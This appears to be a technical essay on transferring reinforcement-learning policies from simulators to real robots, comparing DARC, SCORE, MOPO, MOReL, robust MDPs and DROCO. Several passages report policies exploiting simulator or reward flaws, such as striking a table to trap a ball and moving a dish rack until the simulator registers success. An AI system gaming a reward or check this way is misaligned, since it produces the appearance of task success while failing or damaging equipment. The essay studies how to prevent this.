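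In the humanoid experiment, the task reward was always zero, and simulator episodes lasted 300 steps even if the robot fell. Policies trained without DARC's correction fell almost immediately, since nothing rewarded standing. With the correction, the robot stood for nearly the whole episode. The correction alone produced this behaviour, by penalising the robot for continuing after a fall, which is possible in the simulator but not in deployment. The experiment shows that the penalty can keep a policy from exploiting an artefact, but it can't show an improvement in return, because every policy's return is zero.

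The archery example, in which an archer practises in the wind for an indoor competition, is less convincing. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the classifiers on 10,000 shots in each setting and plotted the corrected score for each angle. The best angle outdoors is 0.8 degrees to the left, but the angle with the highest corrected score also worked well indoors. However, they calculated this score by averaging the exponentials of the corrected rewards and taking the logarithm, whereas DARC maximises the average corrected reward. With exact classifiers, averaging the exponentials is the same as importance weighting, because exp(r + Δr) = exp(r) × p_dep/p_sim.

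They report that plain averages "did not yield meaningful results", perhaps because the average is only a loose lower bound on the quantity they plotted. Their model of the wind suggests a simpler explanation, which is that every shot has the same average penalty. The wind term follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 outdoors, and with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 indoors. The KL divergence between the two is about 9.4 nats, whatever the angle. The archer therefore has no equivalent of the road to choose, and DARC's own objective would still favour aiming left.

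This fits a remark in the same paper that DARC worked best on tasks with many solutions in the simulator, only some of which were incompatible with deployment. Later work has found harder cases. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues, 2023) found that DARC handles broken joints well but may fail with other differences in dynamics. Guo and colleagues report large losses when the joint is broken in the simulator instead. *DADiff* (2026) reports that a similar reward correction fails severely on two tasks.

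The original experiments used only three random seeds per method, and the deployment environment was always another simulation. Liu and colleagues trained in a simulator where all four of a robot's legs worked, then used a real robot with its left hind leg disabled. With their weighted penalty, the robot learned to move forwards and backwards after three hours of real-world practice. It had not learned this after six hours when they trained it only in the real world or continued training a policy from the simulator. This result supports penalising mismatched dynamics on real hardware, but it is not a direct test of DARC because their method learns its own goals and weights the penalty more heavily.

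## Can the policy be kept to actions already seen to work in reality?

DARC requires running partly trained policies in deployment so that its classifiers can learn where the simulator is wrong. In robotics, engineers can often instead record people operating a robot by remote control and train a base policy to imitate them. They can then improve this policy in a simulator while limiting how far it may depart from the original. This limit applies to the policy's actions and not to their consequences, so nobody has to estimate the gap between simulated and real dynamics.

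*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot hand. Its method, SCORE, lets the new policy use any action that the base policy could produce, however rarely.

### Close to the base policy, or within its range?

Suppose 100 people have made the real journey to the goal, 90 by road and 10 on the gravel. A base policy that copies these proportions has an expected return of 8.05 in deployment.

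A distribution constraint keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the base policy's, for example by requiring KL(π ‖ π_base) ≤ 0.5 nats. The traveller can then never take the bridge, because the base policy never takes it, and giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. But the constraint also lets the traveller take the gravel at most about half the time, for a return of 8.25.

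A support constraint requires only that

π_base(a | s) = 0 implies π(a | s) = 0

The traveller can now take the gravel every time and get 8.5. DARC could not find this route with any penalty weight.

The distinction comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot practise. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued that requiring a policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour is too strict. If that behaviour was nearly random, the policy must be too, even when the records contain enough information to learn a good one. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) adds that one closeness setting rarely suits every state, because the policy may need to copy the records closely at a critical moment and have more freedom elsewhere.

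*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite KL(π ‖ π_base) keeps the policy within the support, but that a policy within the support can have an arbitrarily large divergence. Always taking the gravel gives a divergence of 2.3 nats here, and would give 13.8 if only one person in a million had taken it. Some methods instead limit the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to shift the base policy's actions to obtain the new policy's. This limit cannot guarantee that the policy stays within the support, unless the support includes every action, because even a small shift can cross the support's edge.

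The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. A common method adds a penalty for failing to imitate the demonstrations, which Yu and colleagues equate with the opposite order, KL(π_base ‖ π). A traveller who crosses the bridge half the time and otherwise copies the records has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is infinite for a traveller who always takes the gravel, because the base policy often takes the road and this traveller never does. An imitation penalty can therefore allow a policy that often crosses the bridge while ruling out the best policy.

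A support constraint ignores how rare an action was and how it turned out. Suppose one of the 90 people who took the road had tried the bridge instead. The bridge is now in the support, so the traveller always crosses it and gets 1. With the limit of 0.5 nats on KL(π ‖ π_base), the traveller would cross it only 16% of the time and get about 7.1, which is still worse than the base policy's 7.98.

Kumar and colleagues define the support as the actions to which the base policy gives at least a threshold probability, and the policy may use only those actions. A threshold of 5% would exclude the bridge and keep the gravel, but it would also have excluded the gravel if only one person had tried it.

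### Steering a frozen policy

SCORE builds the support constraint into the policy itself. The base policy is a flow policy, a neural network that turns random noise into an action. During training, the network sees mixtures of a demonstrated action a and Gaussian noise z,

x = (1 − τ)z + τa, with τ between 0 and 1

and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, a − z. To choose an action, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps. For a given observation o, the same noise always leads to the same action, written π_base(o, z).

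SCORE freezes this network and trains a second, smaller policy to choose the noise. The frozen network effectively becomes part of the environment, and the noise becomes the action that reinforcement learning optimises. Whatever noise the second policy picks, the robot can only take actions that the frozen network can produce. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced this technique, called DSRL, and used it mostly for practice in the deployment environment, including on real robots.

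However, the network can still produce actions the demonstrators never took. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and the network was trained on almost no extreme values. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore limit each noise value to an interval around zero and tune its width for each task. Zhang and colleagues train their base policy on noise from a ball of fixed radius. When they used unbounded Gaussian noise instead, the policy left the range of the data and learned nothing.

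The safe range of noise also varies between networks. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) found that one large robot model failed when they scaled its noise up or down by more than 5%, while another still worked with noise at a tenth of its usual size. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) keeps the noise close to its usual distribution, which reintroduces a distribution constraint.

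The main version of SCORE also adds a small correction c to the network's output:

a = π_base(o, z) + c

Su and colleagues introduced this combination in *RFS*, using the noise for broad exploration and the correction for local refinement. Yu and colleagues call the version without the correction SCORE-DSRL.

### The guarantee

Yu and colleagues call a pair of a state and an action realisable if some policy has a positive chance of reaching that state and taking that action in the real world. A policy is realisable if every pair it visits in the simulator is realisable. They make three assumptions:

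1. The simulator ranks realisable policies correctly. For any two of them, J_sim(π) ≥ J_sim(π′) implies J_dep(π) ≥ J_dep(π′).
2. The base policy has a safety margin, so actions within some distance δ of its own are also realisable.
3. If a policy is realisable, so is every policy within its support.

Let π_S be the policy in the base policy's support with the highest J_sim, and π* the one with the highest J_dep. If the base policy is realisable, then by the third assumption both of these are too. By definition, J_sim(π_S) ≥ J_sim(π*). The first assumption then gives J_dep(π_S) ≥ J_dep(π*), so training in the simulator finds the best policy in the support. The second assumption extends the argument to the version with corrections, as long as the corrections are smaller than δ.

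They also prove that a distance constraint can exclude the best policy. In one example, a policy makes a single decision by choosing a real number, and the base policy draws this number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is 1 if the number is at least a*, and 0 otherwise. The Wasserstein distance between two policies is at least the difference between their average actions, so a policy within distance ε of the base policy has an average action of at most ε. An optimal policy always chooses at least a*, so its average action is also at least a*. If a* is greater than ε, no optimal policy satisfies the constraint.

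The proof is compatible with large improvements under a distance constraint. With a* = 2 and ε = 1, the base policy succeeds 2.3% of the time, and the best policy the constraint allows succeeds about 68% of the time.

The example also shows that a support constraint can exclude nothing. A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of actions, so its support is the whole number line. If a* were 5, the base policy would choose a rewarded action about three times in ten million, yet a support-constrained policy could choose one every time. The same would be true of a dangerous action that the simulator wrongly rewarded. In practice, the constraint excludes actions only if someone chooses a probability threshold or a limit on the noise.

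### How much do the assumptions assume?

The first assumption rules out any reversed ranking among realisable policies, and therefore any exploitation by them. The support constraint is then needed only to exclude unrealisable policies.

The bridge example shows how much this leaves out. The real bridge sometimes holds, so everything the bridge policy encounters in the simulator can also happen in reality. The policy is realisable, and the simulator is wrong only about the probabilities, so the first assumption is false for the three routes.

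If the real bridge never held, a successful crossing would be unrealisable, and so would the bridge policy. A base policy that had learned from one failed crossing would be unrealisable too, because it would sometimes cross successfully in the simulator. Yu and colleagues treat a policy learned from real data as realisable by construction, but their definition doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns the states the policy visits in the simulator.

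As evidence for the first assumption, they cite *PolaRiS* (2025), which found a strong correlation between simulated and real scores. But *PolaRiS* fine-tuned each policy on demonstrations recorded in simulation and did not train it to maximise simulated reward, so, as with *X2Real*, the correlation doesn't rule out exploitation.

The third assumption follows from the definition of realisability. A policy that takes only actions the base policy might take can reach only states the base policy might reach, but some of those states may be too rare to appear in any recording. Suppose a base policy presses hard with one finger in a tenth of its steps, independently each time. The chance that it presses hard in five given consecutive steps is 1 in 100,000. Yet each press is an action the base policy might take, so the new policy is allowed to press hard at every step. That could break a real finger,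 and a simulator that doesn't model damage wouldn't show it.

Kumar and colleagues' theory reflects this problem. Their bound on the loss from errors in estimated values includes a factor for how far the allowed policies can stray from the data. With a probability threshold ε and a discount factor γ, that factor can exceed the base policy's own by as much as

1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f)

times, where f is how often the base policy visits the rarest state that the allowed policies can reach. If f is 1 in 100,000, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, this is about nine million. A threshold on single actions gives little protection against unusual sequences of them.

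The small correction takes the robot outside the strict support. The second assumption is that some safe margin δ exists, but it does not specify how large δ is. A millimetre may not matter when a hand reaches through empty space, but it may matter a great deal when a fingertip slides under a credit card.

### Eight tasks with a robot hand

Yu and colleagues tested SCORE on eight tasks with a robot arm and a multi-fingered hand, including pinching a cube, screwing in a light bulb, pouring a ball from one cup into another and pushing a soft ball into a goal. They recorded 90 to 170 demonstrations per task and built simulated scenes from scans of the real objects. During training they varied the objects' size, mass, friction and position. They then tested each method in 8 to 24 real-world trials per task.

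SCORE was compared with three other ways of training in the simulator. FPO updates the base policy without any constraint. RialTo adds an imitation penalty. Residual RL adds small corrections to the base policy's actions but doesn't choose the noise.

| Method | Average success in the simulator | Average success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | 62.4% | 26.9% |
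| Residual RL | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE-DSRL | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The base policy's simulated score is so low partly because the simulator varied conditions more than the real trials did.

SCORE-DSRL uses only the noise and Residual RL uses only the corrections, so the table shows what each contributes. Corrections alone raised real-world success by about 22 points, noise alone by 41, and the two together by 52, so most of the improvement didn't require leaving the strict support. SCORE also completed the tasks 36.8% faster than the base policy, compared with 19.0% for Residual RL, which can adjust a slow movement but can't switch to a different one.

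In the ball-pushing task, FPO exploited the simulator by learning to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that only the simulator's contact physics allowed. It succeeded more often than SCORE in simulation (91.1% of attempts versus 50.4%) but less often on the real robot (3 of 15 attempts versus 9 of 15). On the real robot, the FPO policy jammed the hand's thumb into the table. Yu and colleagues report on their project page that repeated forceful movements like this eventually broke one of the hand's fingers.

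FPO's low average has more than one cause. On two tasks it never succeeded even in the simulator, so it had failed to learn them. On the other six it averaged 82% in the simulator but 24% on the robot, compared with 40% for the base policy on the robot. SCORE also averaged higher than FPO in the simulator, although a perfect learner would do at least as well there with fewer restrictions. Steering evidently makes good policies easier to find, which explains part of SCORE's advantage.

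One of RialTo's failures came from the reward, so more accurate physics would not have fixed it. When the task was to put a plate in a dish rack, the policy learned to move the rack until the simulator registered a success, even though the rack held no plate.

The results also bear on the assumption that the simulator ranks realisable policies correctly. On the cube task, SCORE-DSRL scored slightly higher than SCORE in the simulator (97.6% against 96.6%) but lower on the robot (75% against 100%). The reversal is mild because the simulated scores are nearly equal, but the 25-point difference on the robot did not appear in the simulator.

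### Changing the strength of an imitation penalty

Yu and colleagues trained RialTo with five penalty weights to test whether a better-tuned imitation penalty could match SCORE. With a weight of 10, the policy collapsed even in the simulator. With 100, it learned a dangerous strategy far from the demonstrations. With 100,000, it kept the base policy's mistakes. The best weight, 10,000, gave 60% success on the robot, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE.

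This supports the claim that closeness forces a compromise between safety and improvement, but the methods being compared also differ in other ways. RialTo trains a different kind of network with access to the simulator's exact state, then trains another policy to imitate it using only what the real robot can observe. Some of its losses may come from those steps. The researchers also used the weight of 10,000 for all eight tasks, and a different weight might have worked better for some of them.

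Liu, Anwar and colleagues provide further evidence that steering learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot. They tested each policy ten times per task on a real two-armed robot. Steering raised the number of successes from 0 to 6 for putting a cube in a bowl, from 0 to 4 for putting a marker in a cup, and from 3 to 8 for passing a cube from one arm to the other. Before steering on the last task, they fine-tuned the base policy on 50 simulated demonstrations, so its support no longer came from real data alone. They didn't compare steering with unconstrained training, so we can't tell from their experiment whether steering prevented the policy from exploiting the simulator.

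### What the demonstrations must contain

SCORE can only use behaviour that the base policy can already produce, so its results depend on the range of the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues trained two base policies to pinch a cube, both on the same 70 good demonstrations. One also learned from 40 more good grasps, and the other from 40 recoveries from deliberate misses, drops or disturbances. The two policies performed equally well before steering, but afterwards the one trained on recoveries reached 100% success and the other 40%.

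Training can build even on failed attempts. In another test, SCORE reached 30% success with a base policy trained only on demonstrations from the right side of the table. Adding ten recordings of the arm moving towards objects on the left, none of which ended in a successful grasp, raised this to 64%. But allowing failed actions would also allow the bridge, so whether a recorded failure helps or harms depends on whether the simulator simulates its consequences correctly.

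Steering can sometimes adapt a policy to a new object. A policy that SCORE had trained to grasp a bottle picked up a carrot in 22% of attempts. When the researchers steered the same base policy again, with a carrot in the simulator, success rose to 67%. The base policy occasionally pinched the neck of the bottle, and the same pinch worked on a carrot. A base policy trained to grasp cups did not pinch this way, and steering it failed.

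Unfamiliar surroundings caused more trouble. When Yu and colleagues placed extra cubes around the bottle, the base policy stopped working altogether. Steering it with the same cubes in the simulator raised the success rate to 56%, but only on one side of the table. They suspect the base policy could not tell the bottle from the cubes. Steering chooses different noise for the frozen network but does not retrain it to recognise objects.

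## What if nobody knows where the simulator is wrong?

DARC needs deployment data from partly trained policies, and SCORE assumes that the simulator ranks realisable policies correctly. A designer who lacks such data and can't rely on that ranking can still use one of two cautious methods. Pessimism lowers a policy's simulated score wherever the simulator may be unreliable, while a robust Markov decision process scores each policy by its worst return over a set of possible dynamics. Both methods work without knowledge of the simulator's actual errors, but they need a limit on how large those errors could be, and their guarantees fail if the limit is wrong.

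### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy can train in a simulator fitted to records from deployment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward in such a simulator with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and λ converts that distance into points. If the distance is total variation and later returns lie between 0 and B, Tulsiani's bound gives λ = γB.

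Let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u(s, a) over an episode of policy π in the simulator. Replacing the simulated dynamics with the real ones, one step at a time, shows that

|J_sim(π) − J_dep(π)| ≤ λU(π)

MOPO looks for the policy π_M with the highest penalised return, J_sim − λU. For any other policy π,

J_dep(π_M) ≥ J_sim(π_M) − λU(π_M)
≥ J_sim(π) − λU(π)
≥ J_dep(π) − 2λU(π)

The loss therefore depends on how much uncertainty the comparison policy π encounters. If the best policy stays where the simulator is accurate, MOPO finds a policy nearly as good. A simulator should be most accurate for the behaviour in the records it was trained on, so the trained policy should also do about as well as whoever produced those records.

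In the three-route example, B is 10 and there is no discounting, so λ is 10. Suppose u equals the true total variation distance.

| Route | J_sim | Penalty | Penalised return | J_dep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Bridge | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Gravel | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The traveller takes the road. MOPO, like DARC, penalises the gravel for a harmless mismatch. The guarantee allows a loss of up to 16 points compared with the gravel, although the actual loss is 0.5. Multiplying all the rewards by ten made the traveller choose the bridge again under DARC, but it would not under MOPO, because λ would also grow tenfold.

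The estimate of u can be far too low and still prevent exploitation. The road beats the bridge as long as the estimate for the bridge exceeds 0.1, although a valid limit would have to be at least 0.8.

Over long tasks, the theoretical penalty is often much too large. The robot that falls only in reality has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With λ at 99, the penalty is 0.99 per step, which reduces the penalised return to 1 out of 100, although the real return is about 50. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues tune λ rather than use the theoretical value.

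### Ending the episode

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. A state-action pair counts as known if the total variation distance between its simulated and real outcomes is guaranteed to be at most α. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it loses κ points at every step.

Their guarantee depends on T, the step at which the best policy would first reach an unknown pair in deployment. If rewards lie between −R and R, and κ equals R, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

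4γRα/(1 − γ)² + (2R/(1 − γ)) E[γᵀ]

plus terms for imperfect training and errors in the starting conditions. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 200 if the best policy starts with an unknown action, which is the full range of possible returns. It is about 73 if the policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, and 1.3 at step 500. The first term requires great accuracy even for known pairs. With α = 0.01 it is 396, so the guarantee says nothing.

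Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from such records can do much better. In their experiments, MOReL's performance depended on the records it learned from. A simulated half cheetah reached a return of 6,028 with records of a partly trained policy, but only 2,698 with records of random movement.

A threshold can be too strict, because a single unknown action ends the episode. Yu, Thomas and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the threshold and the penalty as parts that designers can combine.

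*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction, but its stopping state has a reward of 0. This deters a policy from entering that state only if continuing would earn a positive total reward. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, stopping early would give the highest total reward.

### When all the networks agree

Nobody knows the error limits that these guarantees require, so both methods use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions should be similar where records are plentiful and differ where records are scarce.

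MOReL trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions are too far apart. In MOPO, each network predicts a normal distribution of next states, and u is the largest spread that any network predicts. A random transition has a large spread even when every network predicts its distribution perfectly, so MOPO penalises random transitions as well as poorly modelled ones. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", but found it accurate enough to work well.

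Neither estimate measures how far the model is from the real dynamics. Suppose the bridge's true chance of holding is 0.1, but four networks predict 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. MOReL's test compares these predictions only with each other. They almost agree, so the test classes the bridge as known, and the traveller crosses it.

Such an error could easily arise if the records dated from when the bridge was new and held nine times in ten. Every network would learn that the bridge holds with a probability near 0.9, and more of the same records would only bring their estimates closer together. Networks with the same design can also extrapolate wrongly in the same way. And any network fitted to Singh's walking data would have no examples of a fall to learn from.

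In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) try to create disagreement within an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate a policy's return. They train the critics on data from an ordinary simulator and from versions with altered physical parameters. Training makes the critics accurate on the ordinary data and pushes them away from their usual targets on the altered data. The researchers then measure how much the critics disagree on a small set of records from deployment. If the disagreement is above a threshold, they widen the range of parameters and train again. Otherwise, they deploy the policy.

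Their theoretical argument for this test is weak. The argument is that any change of parameters outside the training range must change the correct estimates of return. The gravel path is a counterexample, because its return is 8.5 whatever the chance of sliding left. Even if the correct estimates did change, the critics might not disagree about them.

### Early results with pessimism

The first experiments showed that pessimism can prevent exploitation without confining a policy to recorded behaviour. Yu, Thomas and colleagues used records of the simulated ant running straight ahead to train a policy that was rewarded for running at an angle of 30 degrees. Training without the penalty gave a return of 14, and training with it gave 2,531, above the 2,312 of the best recorded episode.

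Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same kind of training without HALT. Without HALT, performance on three of four simulated robots could drop sharply after a few hundred updates, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the learned model. With HALT, performance rose fairly steadily, and returns in the pessimistic simulator never substantially exceeded those in the test environment. The test environment was also a physics simulator, as it was for MOPO.

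Both methods had some of the best scores of 2020 on standard tasks, but MOPO did not always perform as well as the behaviour in its records. On one task with a one-legged robot, simple imitation scored 111.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. MOPO scored 23.7, or 56.0 without its penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also says that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when its data contain it.

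### The worst case over a set of dynamics

A penalty on uncertainty ignores whether an error would do any harm. A robust Markov decision process takes this into account by calculating how low the return could fall. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives each state and action an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a), which contains every next-state distribution that the designer considers possible. Together these sets define a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics. A policy's robust score is its lowest expected return over that set:

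J_rob(π) = min J_P(π), over all P in 𝒫

Training looks for the policy π_R with the highest robust score. One can picture an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the worst dynamics for it. If the real dynamics are in the set, then for any policy π,

J_dep(π_R) ≥ J_rob(π_R) ≥ J_rob(π)

The loss compared with π is therefore at most J_dep(π) − J_rob(π), which is how much π's return would fall under the worst dynamics in the set.

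Suppose the designer knows only that the bridge holds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The bridge's worst-case expected return is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so a traveller choosing between the bridge and the road takes the road. If the chance of sliding left on the gravel has the same range, the gravel's worst case is still 8.5, because the return is the same on both sides. That is better than the road, so a traveller with all three routes available takes the gravel, which DARC and MOPO both reject.

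Now suppose the designer is overconfident and uses a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for the bridge. The bridge's worst case rises to 8.5, which beats the road and ties with the gravel. A traveller choosing between bridge and road crosses the bridge and gets 1. If the range started at 0.86, the bridge would beat the gravel as well. The guarantee doesn't apply because the real chance of 0.1 is outside the set.

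### Rectangularity

For tasks with many steps, the calculation is much easier if the opponent's choice for one state and action never limits the choices for any other. This property is called rectangularity, because the set of possible dynamics is then a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The best robust return from each state, V(s), then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

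V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The ordinary Bellman equation has no minimum, because it uses a single known p. A program can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

The opponent may choose different probabilities each time the policy returns to the same state and action. Iyengar proves that this freedom does not affect the worst case of a policy that stays the same over time. The method therefore also covers the common situation where the real dynamics are unknown but fixed.

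Rectangularity can exaggerate the danger when one unknown factor affects several steps. Suppose a longer journey has two crossings, each worth 10 points if it succeeds. The first is an ordinary bridge that needs low water, which has probability p, and the second is a floating bridge that needs high water, which has probability 1 − p. The expected total is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for any p. But if p can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a rectangular set lets the opponent choose p = 0.1 for the first crossing and p = 0.9 for the second. The worst case drops to 1 + 1 = 2, and the traveller would prefer a safe route worth 3.

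Dropping rectangularity altogether makes the problem much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the best policy may then have to depend on the whole history, because early outcomes can reveal which dynamics are real. Even calculating one policy's worst case can be NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

An intermediate assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps different states independent but lets one factor affect all the actions in a state. Suppose the traveller must choose between the ordinary and the floating bridge. Either has a worst case of 1, but choosing each half the time has an expected return of 5 at any water level. The Bellman equation for this case therefore maximises over randomised choices:

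V(s) = max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here the sum runs over actions and next states.

### How large should the set be?

Iyengar builds uncertainty sets from recorded trials. If p̂ is the distribution observed in n trials, the set contains every p with KL(p ‖ p̂) ≤ t. A standard statistical approximation gives the t for which the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. For two outcomes and 95% confidence, t is about 1.92/n. Finding the worst p in the set reduces to a search over a single number, so the robust calculation takes only slightly longer than the ordinary one. Iyengar credits this result to Nilim and El Ghaoui.

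Suppose again that the records date from when the bridge was new. If it held in 90 of 100 crossings, the set runs from about 0.84 to 0.95. The bridge's worst case is 8.4, so the traveller takes the gravel. If it held in 900 of 1,000, the set runs from 0.88 to 0.92. The worst case rises to 8.8, so the traveller crosses the bridge. The extra records reduce the uncertainty from chance, but they don't reduce the main danger, which is that the bridge has changed since they were made.

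Grand-Clément gives the precise guarantee in an exercise. The trained policy is at least as likely to achieve its worst-case score or better as the set is to contain the real dynamics. The set contains the real dynamics only if every part of it is right at once. If 100 state-action pairs each have an independent set with a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chance that all the sets contain it is below 1%, although the policy may still achieve its score if some do not.

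Sets based on this KL divergence also exclude any outcome missing from the records. If the bridge held in all 20 recorded crossings, any distribution with a chance of collapse has an infinite divergence from p̂, so the set contains only the distribution in which the bridge never collapses.

### Shifts in training and again in deployment

A deployment environment may change after people have recorded it, for example because a robot's joints wear out. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both such changes and the simulator's own errors. Its program has many records from a simulator and fewer from deployment, and cannot practise in either.

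They first tested an existing method for such mixed records on a simulated one-legged robot. The trained policy's score fell by 41% after a moderate change to the robot's movement and by 72% after a severe one. The drops were larger when the researchers kept only a tenth of the deployment records.

Their own method, DROCO, is pessimistic only about the simulator's records. It learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For a record from deployment, the learning target is the usual

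r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over next actions a′ that occur in the records. For a record from the simulator, DROCO replaces s′ with the worst state within a distance ε of it:

r + γ min max Q(s̄, a′), with s̄ within ε of s′

In this example, the bridge's value depends on the choice of ε. If a collapse is within ε of a successful crossing, every simulated crossing counts as a collapse and the bridge is worth 0. Otherwise, the bridge keeps its simulated return of 9.

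Qiao and colleagues prove that the learned values are never too high for the simulator's records if every outcome possible in deployment is within ε of each simulated outcome. If ε is larger than this requires, the extra distance also protects against later changes in deployment. But a larger ε can make the values too low, by up to 2γεK/(1 − γ), where K limits how fast Q changes from one state to another.

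They present replacing s′ as equivalent to taking the worst case over all dynamics within a Wasserstein distance of ε. The replacement is weaker, because Wasserstein distance is an average of how far probability moves. With the same average, an opponent could move half the probability twice as far, leave the rest in place, and reach a cliff more than ε away.

The practical version of DROCO trains an ensemble of networks on the deployment records and uses the lowest value among their predicted next states, instead of searching around the simulated outcome. Qiao and colleagues admit that these predictions can't cover all the outcomes their proof requires, so some values may still be too high. An error shared by all the networks would go unnoticed here too. The method also puts a weight on the pessimism, where 1 gives the full worst case. The best weight was 1 on one task and 0.1 on another.

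In tests where joint movement was restricted in the simulator's records, DROCO had the best score on nine of 16 combinations of simulated robot and data quality.

| Method | Total score over 16 tasks |
|---|---|
| DROCO | 1,105.2 |
| Next best method (OTDF) | 969.8 |
| Ordinary offline training on the mixed records (IQL) | 925.4 |
| Reward correction based on classifiers (DARA) | 923.0 |

DARA applies the idea behind DARC to fixed records, and here it did no better than simply mixing them.

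The researchers then changed the deployment environment after training, and reported one half-cheetah task in detail. Before the changes, OTDF scored 79.6 and DROCO 67.4. After a mild change to joint movement, DROCO lost 19% of its score and OTDF lost more than half. After a mild change to the robot's body, DROCO lost 42% and OTDF 62%. DROCO therefore scored higher than OTDF after both changes, but it lost more from the change to the body, and its simulator records contained no differences of that kind.

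## Can any restriction rule exploitation out?

Exploitation requires a reversed pair, two policies that the simulator and deployment rank in opposite orders. A small enough set of policies contains no such pair. For example, if the traveller may use only the road and the gravel, the simulator never ranks a worse policy above a better one. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that most of the sets that reinforcement learning uses cannot have this property.

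The theorem makes exceptions for equivalent and trivial dynamics. Two sets of dynamics are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, including ties. The simulator that omits a 3-point toll on every route is equivalent to deployment, although all its scores are wrong. Dynamics are trivial if every policy has the same expected return. A simulator in which all three routes returned 8 could not reverse any ranking, but the traveller would learn nothing from it.

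### Sets with room for small changes

A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes a policy that stays in the set when its action probabilities change slightly, in any combination. Skalse and colleagues describe such sets as having "volume". For the traveller, each policy is a point in a triangle with the three routes at its corners. Any patch of the triangle with some area contains an open subset, but a line or a few separate points do not.

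The theorem states that every pair of dynamics is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless the two dynamics are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

This is easiest to see for policies with a memory, which can toss a coin at the start of an episode and act on the result until the end. Suppose the best policy returns 10 in both environments, the worst returns 0 in both, and a third returns 6 in the simulator and 4 in deployment. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and the worst returns 5 on average in both environments. The third policy returns more than the coin-tossing policy in the simulator and less in deployment, so the two form a reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues used this argument for rewards, and it also works for dynamics.

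The proof is harder for policies that depend only on the current state, because averaging two policies' action probabilities is not the same as choosing one of them at random and following it throughout. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, an agent that chooses at random between "always go left" and "always go right" keeps going in one direction, while an agent that averages their probabilities picks a new direction at every step.

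The 2026 proof compares each policy's gradient of expected return in the simulator with its gradient in deployment. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises the return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises J_sim and lowers J_dep. Small steps from the policy in that direction and in the opposite direction give two policies that form a reversed pair.

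The only other possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. The dynamics must then be equivalent, for these reasons:

1. With finitely many states and actions, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function on a small patch determines its behaviour everywhere, so the gradients also point the same way outside the patch.
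2. Any two policies with the same J_sim lie on a path along which J_sim is constant. J_dep is constant along that path too, because its gradient has the same direction, so the two policies also have the same J_dep.
3. J_dep therefore depends only on J_sim, and it rises whenever J_sim rises. The two environments rank all policies identically.

The path in the second step exists because the return is linear in the visit counts, and the possible visit counts form a convex set. The visit counts of all policies with the same return therefore also form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them stays within it.

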